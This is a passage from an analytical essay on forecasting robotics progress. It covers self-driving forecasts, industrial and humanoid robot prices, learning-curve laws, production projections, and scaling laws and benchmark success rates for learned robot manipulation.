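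The forecast would probably have failed even without the accident. Waymo's total mileage grew elevenfold in 2023, slightly faster than the rate cited for Cruise, and Waymo had no comparable setback. If the total had grown tenfold a year from then on, it would have reached a billion miles by the end of 2025, but it reached only 170.7 million. Hubbard gives Waymo's record for California as about 51,000 rides a day, or a twentieth of a million, in September 2026, a year after the forecast date.

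### Christiano's bets and Brooks's dated predictions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano also predicted self-driving cars too early, although he wasn't extending a curve. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people in ten American cities would be able to hail one by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He mainly argued that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from current limitations. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018.

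He conceded in July 2023, when only Phoenix clearly qualified. Looking back, he thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable in 2016, and 10% would have been about as bad an estimate as 60%. He had underestimated the gap between a car that drives pretty well and one that drives well enough to need no driver.

Christiano then gave a new forecast, with a median of about two and a half years until the service reached ten of the 50 largest American cities, which pointed to January 2026. According to Infobae, Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by October. If at least ten of those cities are large enough and open to the public, the original bet was about three years too early and the new median was less than a year off. Both forecasts concern how widely the cars are used rather than how well they drive. Once its cars are good enough, a company can add cities quickly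 even if the distance between crashes stays the same.

Brooks took the opposite view. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on 1 January 2018, he put dates on his predictions and explained that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first successful demonstration. He published a new scorecard on 1 January 2026 and revisited the list later that year. Waymo's history fits his point. The drive around Palo Alto that impressed Karpathy was in about 2014. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and took another six years to reach 15 cities.

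## Robot prices and production

Robots can also improve by getting cheaper, and Moore's law should help most with the cost of their computers. In the lecture that compares the Cart with Stanley, Brooks used his rate of 1.45 times a year to calculate that a robot built in 2018 would have about 40 times the computing power of one built in 2008 at the same price, provided its maker spent the same share of its costs on computation.

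A customer who wants a cheaper robot rather than a cleverer one gains much less. Suppose a robot costs $10,000 to build, including $2,000 for the computer. Ten years later the same computing costs about $50, so the robot costs $8,050. All later doublings combined can save at most another $50.

The rest of a robot's cost is in parts that have to move things. A transistor handles information, so it still works when engineers shrink it, and a smaller one is cheaper and faster. A motor's strength depends on how much copper and magnet it contains, and a small gear breaks under a load that a large one can bear. Batteries have become much cheaper, but a robot still has to carry the chemicals that store its energy. Brooks's list of exponentials that help robots includes memory, wireless bandwidth and the cost of sensors, but not motors, gears or batteries.

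### Replacing precision with software

Brooks's workaround was to use computation in place of mechanical precision. His example was the series elastic actuator, a motor and gearbox with a spring between them and the load.

In a conventional factory arm, the joints are as stiff as possible, so that the computer can work out where the hand is from the angles of the motors. This requires precise, expensive gears. With a spring in the joint, the computer can control force instead. A spring stretched by a distance x pulls back with a force

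F = −kx

where k is its stiffness. A sensor measures the stretch, the computer works out the force, and the motor turns until the force is right. Because the spring sits beyond the gearbox, the computer can correct for friction in cheap gears. The spring also absorbs shocks, and the arm gives way when someone bumps into it.

The low-cost version in Brooks's lecture had a serious flaw, hysteresis, in which the stretch at a given force depends on whether the load is rising or falling, so the formula alone would give wrong forces. But a simple model accounted for almost all of the error, and the software could calibrate the model automatically. A computer the size of a stick of gum, which had cost about $100 three years earlier, controlled all the joints in real time. Brooks also showed a force-controlled arm that he priced at $150.

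Replacing precise gears with software saves money, but mostly only once. Further doublings of computing power don't make the remaining motor, spring and metal cheaper. Costs would keep falling exponentially only if software kept replacing more hardware. A soft joint is also harder to position exactly. Brooks's company, later renamed Rethink Robotics, launched a two-armed robot with these actuators in 2012 for $22,000, and closed in 2018.

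Robot makers still disagree about how far software can substitute for hardware. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that the company Physical Intelligence does high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, by contrast, has about 50 actuators per hand.

### What industrial robots cost

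The longest price records cover industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and assemble in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, published these prices in its yearly reports, and *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) compiled several series from those reports.

One robot price index covers 1990 to 2005 and uses the list prices of two clearly defined models from each of five multinational producers. At fixed exchange rates, these prices fell by 46%. After adjustment for quality, they fell by 78%.

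The adjusted index estimates what a robot with 2005 features would have cost in earlier years. The federation weighted the control unit at 20% and the mechanical parts at 80%. For the control unit, it used the American price index for computers. For the mechanical parts, it tracked payload, accuracy, speed and reach, and assumed that costs rise in proportion to improvements in these. Part of the fall in the adjusted index therefore comes from Moore's law, through the computer price index.

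The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels made these price falls widely known with *Robots at Work* (2015), a study of robots in 17 countries. SNS's *Robots at work*, a summary of their findings, reports that the price of a robot halved between 1990 and 2005, and that the quality-adjusted price fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level. These figures agree with the federation's index but don't independently confirm it, because Graetz and Michaels relied on the federation's data.

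| Measure | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing, at Brooks's rate | 1950–2000 | 1.9 years |
| List price of a robot, adjusted for quality | 1990–2005 | 7 years |
| List price of a robot, unadjusted | 1990–2005 | 17 years |
| Average price of a robot in China | 2007–2019 | 18 years |
| Average price in North America | 1990–2019 | 27 years |
| Average price in Germany | 1990–2019 | 29 years |

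At Brooks's rate, the cost of computing halved about eight times in the 15 years to 2005, while the quality-adjusted price of a robot halved about twice. Robot prices fell further relative to other goods, because American consumer prices rose by about half over the same period. Adjusted for this inflation, robot prices halved about every ten years, or about every five and a half years when also adjusted for quality. Even the faster rate is much slower than computing's, and slower than the rough guess in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years.

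The fall in price also slowed after 1999. The adjusted price halved about every five years between 1990 and 1999, but at the pace of 1999 to 2005 it would have taken nearly 18 years to halve again. The federation carried out a new survey for the years from 2001, so a change of method may explain some of the slowdown. In Germany the average robot cost $47,000 in 2001 and $50,000 in 2019.

Average prices are a poor guide to progress, however, because they are total sales divided by the number of robots. They fall when customers choose smaller robots, as many have in recent years, and rise when customers choose larger ones. The Italian average rose from $103,000 in 1990 to $173,000 in 2008, but this does not show that robots got worse. Price trends also differ by type of robot. In Japan, the price of welding robots fell substantially but that of assembly robots fell less, according to *Robots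 and Employment*.

For Japan, *Measuring robot quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues) estimates the quality of the average robot by dividing an unadjusted price index by the Bank of Japan's quality-adjusted one. It finds that quality improved about three percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. But the method misses new uses that come from better software, so it would record no improvement if new software let an old arm sort parcels.

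The federation estimates that the robot makes up about a third of the cost of a complete system, and computers, software and other equipment make up the rest. Halving the robot's price would therefore cut the total by only about a sixth.

### Humanoids and robot dogs

Prices of walking robots appear to have fallen much faster. Denain and Rivière report that entry-level quadrupeds, or robot dogs, cost about $1,600, and that Chinese manufacturers have cut prices by more than 90% relative to the American firm Boston Dynamics. For humanoids, Forethought estimated production costs at roughly $30,000 to $150,000 in May 2025.

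Some smaller models sell for less. The Chinese company Unitree announced its G1 humanoid in May 2024 at $16,000 and its R1 in July 2025 at $5,900. 1X priced its household robot NEO at $20,000. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives Unitree's 2025 revenue as 1.70 billion yuan and its humanoid shipments as more than 5,500. Customers therefore paid an average of no more than about $45,000 per humanoid, even if none of that revenue came from the thousands of robot dogs Unitree also sold.

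A fair halving time for humanoid prices would need the price of a robot with the same abilities at two dates, and no such series exists. The price fell from $16,000 for the G1 to $5,900 for the R1 in 14 months, which would be a halving about every ten months, twice as fast as computing, but the R1 is a different robot. It weighs about 25 kilograms, compared with 35 for the G1, and lasts about an hour on a charge. It can run and turn cartwheels, but the basic version has no movable fingers, so it can't pick up a cup. The $1,600 robot dog has no arm.

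More expensive machines don't do much useful work yet either. The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026) explains that most buyers are universities and government-backed projects, which use the robots for research, education and demonstrations. Humanoids still have trouble with dexterity and with doing varied tasks for long periods without help. Unitree warns in its prospectus that large-scale commercial use remains uncertain.

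Humanoid robots have become visibly more athletic. In August 2026 Unitree presented one that can jump two metres from a standing start and run at 12.66 metres a second, faster than any human, according to Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* (2026). A robot's speed, like the Stanford Cart's ability to follow a line, is little evidence of what else the robot can do.

### Date or cumulative production

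A forecast of robot prices also depends on whether they follow Moore's law or Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues tested both laws and four other formulas by making forecasts from past dates, using records that cover 10 to 39 years for each technology.

| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
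| Moore | The date | Slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse over long periods |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

Goddard's formula attributes falling costs entirely to economies of scale. Since it did only a little worse than Wright's, large factories probably matter as well as experience. Nordhaus's formula, which combines Moore's and Wright's, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They couldn't separate the effect of time from the effect of production in the records.

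A few lines of algebra show why. Suppose cumulative production x doubles every D years and cost y halves every H years:

x = x₀ × 2^(t/D)

y = y₀ × 2^(−t/H)

Solving the first equation for time gives t = D × log₂(x/x₀). Putting this into the second gives

y = y₀ × (x/x₀)^(−D/H)

If production doubles every D years and cost halves every H years, cost follows Wright's law with an exponent w of D/H. For example, if production doubles every three years and cost halves every six, w is 0.5, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 29%.

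The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. If production in the example began to double every 18 months, the cost would halve every three years under Wright's law but still every six under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to test the difference.

A fitted exponent can also be misleading. In one automotive series in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, costs fell by about 7% a year while cumulative production grew by less than 3%. The fitted exponent of 2.8 implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 86%. More likely, something other than production was reducing costs.

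Nobody knows how quickly robot costs fall as production grows. Forethought found no trustworthy data and listed only one estimate, in which costs halve with every doubling of production. That estimate came from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't publish the underlying data. Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole is that costs halve with every three doublings of production.

### Five kinds of robot

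Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022. The last two columns below apply Wright's law to their growth rates, using first ARK's estimate and then the figure for the whole economy:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every | Cost halves every (ARK) | Cost halves every (economy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
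| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 2.8 years | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 10.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 8 years | 25 years |

If Wright's law holds, robot arms should get cheaper slowly because the industry is old and grows slowly, and humanoids should get cheaper quickly as long as their output keeps doubling. Humanoid prices should fall more slowly once that growth slows, so an accurate price forecast requires an accurate production forecast.

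Some of the production figures are doubtful. Denain and Rivière credit Unitree with about 40% of the world market for quadrupeds, which would be 32,000 of the 81,000 made in 2025. But Unitree sold only 33,294 quadrupeds in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its prospectus, as reported by Xinhua. Even with fast growth, 2025 is very unlikely to account for nearly all of those sales, so either the 81,000 total or the 40% share is probably too high.

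### Seventy-five million humanoids by 2031

Extending these trends to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These figures appear to be cumulative production rather than output in 2031 alone. For example, if annual production of wheeled robots doubles every 3.5 years, it would reach about 108 million in 2031, and the total for all years up to then would be roughly 600 million.

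Denain and Rivière find most of these projections plausible if current pilot projects succeed, but call the one for humanoids much more speculative. The starting numbers are tiny, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids in three years, more than 5,500 of them in 2025, so it sold at most about 130 in the previous two years combined. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so current sales are weak evidence of how many a warehouse or a household would buy.

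The trend is also short, with only three yearly changes between 2022 and 2025, too few to apply Farmer and Lafond's forecast-error formula. The projection also depends heavily on the doubling time. If output was 16,000 robots in 2025, output in 2031 would be 66 million if it doubled every six months, 4 million if it doubled every nine months, and 1 million if it doubled every year.

Unitree's growth already shows signs of slowing. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 but grew by only 49% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Global Times. The number of robots may have grown faster than revenue because prices are falling, but revenue doubling every 21 months is much slower than output doubling every six.

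Production that doubles every six months quadruples every year. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of tanks grew 4.5-fold, after the government had converted car factories to make them. Humanoid production would have to grow almost as fast as wartime tank production for six years, without a government able to order it.

Parts could become scarce long before then. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The basic design that Denain and Rivière analysed needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. On the current trend, humanoid output would pass 500,000 a year in 2028. Suppliers can expand because making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision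 that chips do, and Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

They also estimated how production would grow if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to make demand almost unlimited. New factories take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so output could not rise for much of 2028. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. The six-month doubling gives 16 million for 2030 without assuming any such surge in demand.

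## Learned manual skills and scaling laws

The robots whose navigation Brooks praised around 2005 did not handle objects. By 2026, robots could fold shirts, pack phones and tie knots, mostly using skills learned from recorded examples. Researchers have found that failures tend to decrease predictably with more examples. Manual skills would double at a steady rate only if the supply of examples kept doubling too, and nobody has tested these skills in the same way for long enough to show that they do.

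### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", into movements. Developers train it on many tasks and often on many kinds of robot, in the hope that a new job will then need few new examples. The usual procedure is:

1. People demonstrate tasks, either by steering a robot remotely or by doing the job themselves with hand-held grippers that record their own motion.
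2. The network receives the images from one moment and predicts the next movements. Training adjusts it until its predictions come close to what the person did.
3. Developers train it further on a smaller set of demonstrations for one robot and one job.
4. At work, the network predicts a short burst of movement, the robot carries it out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that keeps the last 30 seconds of video in memory and plans movements in steps of a hundredth of a second.

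### Sartor and Thompson's pooled exponents

A scaling law is a fitted power law that links a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing used to train it. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, used the form

error rate = (A/N)^a + E

Here N is the resource, a is the exponent, A is a constant and E is an offset, which acts as a floor if it is positive. They searched 327 papers, mostly about grasping and moving objects, for experiments that reported success rates at several values of N. About 13% of the papers had any. These papers yielded 424 scaling studies, because many repeated the experiment for several tasks, but only 214 of the studies had three or more data points. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate curve to each of these and averaged the exponents that fell between 0 and 1:

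| Resource | Studies | Mean exponent | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve the error (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 0.217 | 24-fold |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 0.172 | 56-fold |
| Training compute | 24 | 0.141 | 0.105 | 736-fold |

The last column is mostly extrapolation, because the typical data study compared amounts of data only ten times apart. At the median exponent, ten times the data cuts the error by just 39%. The good fits are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through many sets of three points. The straight line that Sartor and Thompson used for comparison has only two adjustable numbers.

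A bigger weakness is that the averages combine unlike tasks. All 24 compute studies come from one paper, and the average exponent ranged from 0.05 for one group of tasks to 0.304 for another. Halving the error takes a million times as much compute in the first group and ten times as much in the second, so the overall average describes neither group. For data, the mean exponent was 0.389 for familiar tasks and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones, which a household robot would mostly face. Halving the error therefore takes 6 times as much data for familiar tasks and 87 times as much for unfamiliar ones.

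Sartor and Thompson acknowledge much of this. They point out that researchers define success differently, often test robots in conditions that overlap with the training data, and tend to leave out tasks that a robot always fails. They meant the exponents to describe how models improve in general, and they warn against using them to predict a particular robot's performance. The best success rate in each study averaged 67%, below the 99% or more that they think factories and homes often need.

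### Controlled experiments

A single team can hold the task, robot and scoring constant. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to pour water from a bottle and to place a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in each. They then trained the robot on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the places and tested it in eight new ones, where people scored each stage of the task.

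The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of places and objects. Sartor and Thompson give the exponents as 0.45 to 0.84, so halving the shortfall took between two and five times as much variety. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, and with 32 places the gains ended at around 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. Lin and colleagues then had four people spend an afternoon recording two new tasks in this way. The robot folded towels in new places 87.5% of the time and unplugged chargers 90%.

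They based each fit on six points. The fit for the mouse task predicts a score of 99% with 1,191 places, 37 times as many as they tried. They left that prediction for others to check. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found similar exponents, 0.76 for throwing away rubbish and 0.72 for fetching drinks, but with confidence intervals from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Its results also curved away from a pure power law, as they would if the robot were approaching a limit.

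The required precision matters at least as much as variety. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated arm push a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between them:

| Clearance | Exponent | Demonstrations needed to halve the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as many |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
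| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |

The robot, the learning method and the task are the same in every row, yet the cost of halving the failures rises fifteenfold as the gap shrinks by 6 millimetres. For a fixed success rate, Xu and colleagues fitted the number of demonstrations N to the clearance P with

log N = m/(P − c) + n

where m, n and c are constants. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations grows without limit. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres, so on this formula no amount of data would get the robot to fit a peg with 2 millimetres to spare. A camera on the wrist or better demonstrations lowered c. The experiment was a simulation, with a single training run behind each point, but it suggests that more of the same data can't always make up for a missing sensor.

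### From a power law to an exponential

A scaling law has no dates in it. To get a trend over time, one has to add an assumption about how fast the resource grows. Suppose the error falls as a power of N, and N doubles every T years:

error = k × N^(−a)

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

error = k × N₀^(−a) × 2^(−a × t/T)

The error therefore halves every T/a years. The average number of attempts between failures is one divided by the fraction of attempts that fail, so it doubles every T/a years. For manual skills, this number is the equivalent of an autonomous car's range.

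Scaling exponents can be combined with Moore's law to estimate how quickly error would fall. At Brooks's rate, computing power per dollar doubles every 1.87 years. With a constant budget and Sartor and Thompson's mean exponent of 0.141 for compute, the error would halve every 13 years. The exponent for data is higher, at 0.276, so the error would halve every 3.6 years if the amount of data doubled every year. For the error to halve every two years, matching Brooks's two-year doubling, the amount of data would have to double every 6.6 months.

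At least one company appeared to be keeping up that pace. According to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation in November 2025. By April 2026 Generalist had more than half a million. That is a doubling time of 5.6 months, which would halve the error every 20 months, or every three years on unfamiliar tasks. (Generalist records people wearing sensors, so exponents from robot demonstrations may not apply.)

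The two totals don't show that the growth was exponential, though. In November Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, and five months at that rate would have brought the total to nearly half a million hours. If the company continued at that rate, it would need about 11 years to multiply its data by 12 and halve the error. The next halving would take more than 130 years. The exponent is the same as in the exponential case, and only the growth of the data differs.

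*Mind to Hand* (2025) found that robot data lose value with each repetition, so training on the same recordings again is a poor substitute for new ones. A positive floor E would also end the exponential improvement, however fast the data grew.

Some recent results don't lead to an exponential at all. Several groups have trained models on first-person video of people using their hands and measured how well the models predict movements. *EgoScale* (2026), with 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, and *HumanScale* (2026), with 100 to 5,000, both found that the prediction error L follows

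L = p − q × ln N

where p and q are constants. If N doubles every T years, L falls by q × ln 2 in every period of T years. Exponentially growing data then buy only a steady, linear improvement. The formula must fail eventually, because it would make the error negative.

Prediction error is also only an indirect measure of success. *EgoScale* reports that this error predicted real robots' performance well, while Lin and colleagues found that it often did not.

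### The 100,000-year data gap

The main dispute in the field is whether the data can keep doubling. In *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (2023), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected scaling laws for individual robot tasks but pointed out that "you can't really scrape datasets for robotics". Somebody has to make the data for robots, whereas language models could be trained on text already on the internet.

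In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and he called the shortage of comparable robot data a 100,000-year gap. He thought conventional engineering could help close the gap by making robots useful enough to sell, so that they could collect data as they worked.

Generalist's half a million hours equal 57 years of continuous recording. Reaching Goldberg's 100,000 years would take another 10.8 doublings, or about five years if the data double every 5.6 months. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, it would take almost 1,700 years. But Goldberg's figure is not a measured requirement, since nobody knows how many hours of manipulation correspond to an hour of reading, or whether a capable robot needs as much training data as a language model.

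In the same year, Brooks objected that the data were the wrong kind. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that human dexterity depends on touch, for which a hand has about 17,000 sensors, and that video of people's hands leaves out the forces they feel. Engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and images before neural networks learned from them, but they had no such tradition for touch. The peg experiment supports part of his argument, because better sensing moved a limit that demonstrations could not. But robots have since learned to tie knots and open jars, so he may have underestimated how much robots can do with cameras.

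Those who expect the gap to close have three main sources in mind:

**Human video** is much easier to collect than robot data, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes Dyna-2, a model trained on a million hours of it. It is unclear how useful an hour of human video is compared with an hour of robot data. In *HumanNet* (2026), 1,000 hours of human video were about as useful as 100 hours of robot data, while *HumanScale* found human video more useful hour for hour. *EgoStudy* (2026) cautions that human hands move differently from a robot's, even when they are tracked perfectly.

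More computing can generate more simulated data, which would let robots benefit from Moore's law. If data per dollar doubled at Brooks's rate, the error would halve about every seven years at the mean exponent for data. But Sartor and Thompson note that robots that learn in simulation often struggle in real conditions.

**Working fleets.** Recording 100,000 years of data in one year would take 100,000 robots working without a break. The world already makes more than five times that many robotic arms a year, so a fleet that size is feasible. But most arms repeat one motion in one place, and Lin's robot learned little more in a place after about 50 examples there.

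In late 2025 Generalist said robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company sells robot models, and it didn't claim to have enough data for every task. It also found that computing still matters, as Moravec would have expected. A model with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while one with seven billion kept improving.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The highest success rates come from the developers' own tests. In April 2026 Generalist reported that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success on tasks where its predecessor, GEN-0, had averaged 64%, with about an hour of robot data per task. It folded a box in 12 seconds instead of 34 and packed a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds. It also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help. If that was the only attempt, the run rules out a failure rate above 1 in 600 with 95% confidence.

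At 99% reliability and 12 seconds a box, GEN-1 folds for about 20 minutes between failures. GEN-0, at 81% and 34 seconds, lasted about three minutes. The conversion METR used for Tesla gives a 50% time horizon of two minutes for GEN-0 and 14 minutes for GEN-1. In an eight-hour shift of continuous folding, GEN-1 would still fail about 24 times.

Data alone can't account for this gain. The company's data less than doubled between the models, which at the mean exponent would have cut the average failure rate from 36% to about 30%, but the rate fell to 1%. A forecast from the scaling law would have been much too pessimistic. Generalist also credits more computing, learning from the robot's own attempts, and new methods of training and control.

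Other developers tested harder or less familiar tasks. Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.7* (2026) evaluates one model on several kinds of robot. According to The Decoder, the model folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. A partner quoted by Physical Intelligence says that success rates and speed rose with each earlier model in customers' operations, but its staff still intervene remotely. *Motus2* (2026) reports an average success rate of 84% on five robot-hand tasks, from 60% for putting down a phone to 100% for placing a ball. Each task was attempted only 20 times, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

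The best outside test is Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for two-armed robots run by the robotics company XDOF, with 30 attempts at each task. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

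| Model | Tested by | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Developer | Folding boxes, 12 seconds each | 99% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Developer | Folding T-shirts on an unfamiliar robot | 80% |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Developer | Ten short tasks, after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| Motus2, August 2026 | Developer | Five tasks for a robot hand | 84% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | XDOF | 16 tasks for two arms | 41% |

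These rows don't show a trend. Generalist's averages for its three models went from 64% to 99% to 59% in nine months, but the last model, GEN-1.5, had to learn each task from a single demonstration. It reached 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task.

### The missing long-run series

There is no long-run data series comparing robots built years apart on the same manipulation tasks, with the same objects and scoring. Sartor and Thompson found no standard benchmark that would make results from different studies comparable.

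Ember-0's two Astra results are like-for-like, but they are only two months apart, and the growth rate depends on the measure used. The success rate doubled in slightly less than two months, and at that pace it would pass 100% in another two and a half months. The failure rate fell from 80.4% to 58.8%, which is equivalent to halving every 4.4 months. At that pace, the model would need more than two years to reach 99% success.

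The closest thing to a longer series is an index from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models for their developers. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the best model's odds of beating π0, an early Physical Intelligence model. The odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, doubling about every nine and a half months. They then rose more than ninefold in three months, which Playground describes as a doubling every five weeks. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. This suggests robots can use knowledge from outside robot data, although OpenAI and Anthropic may have included some robot data in their training.

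November's odds of 104 to 1 don't mean that a robot can do 104 times as many tasks. A simpler measure is the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. It rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August and then to 43% by November. Playground has tracked these benchmarks only since January 2025. It forecasts that robots will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading benchmark within a year, based on a pace that had lasted about three months.

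New tests can also bring scores back to zero. Robots' Last Exam opened to the public on 28 November 2026 with ten workplace scenes, including making milk tea and coffee and working as a cashier. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable both scored zero on manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).
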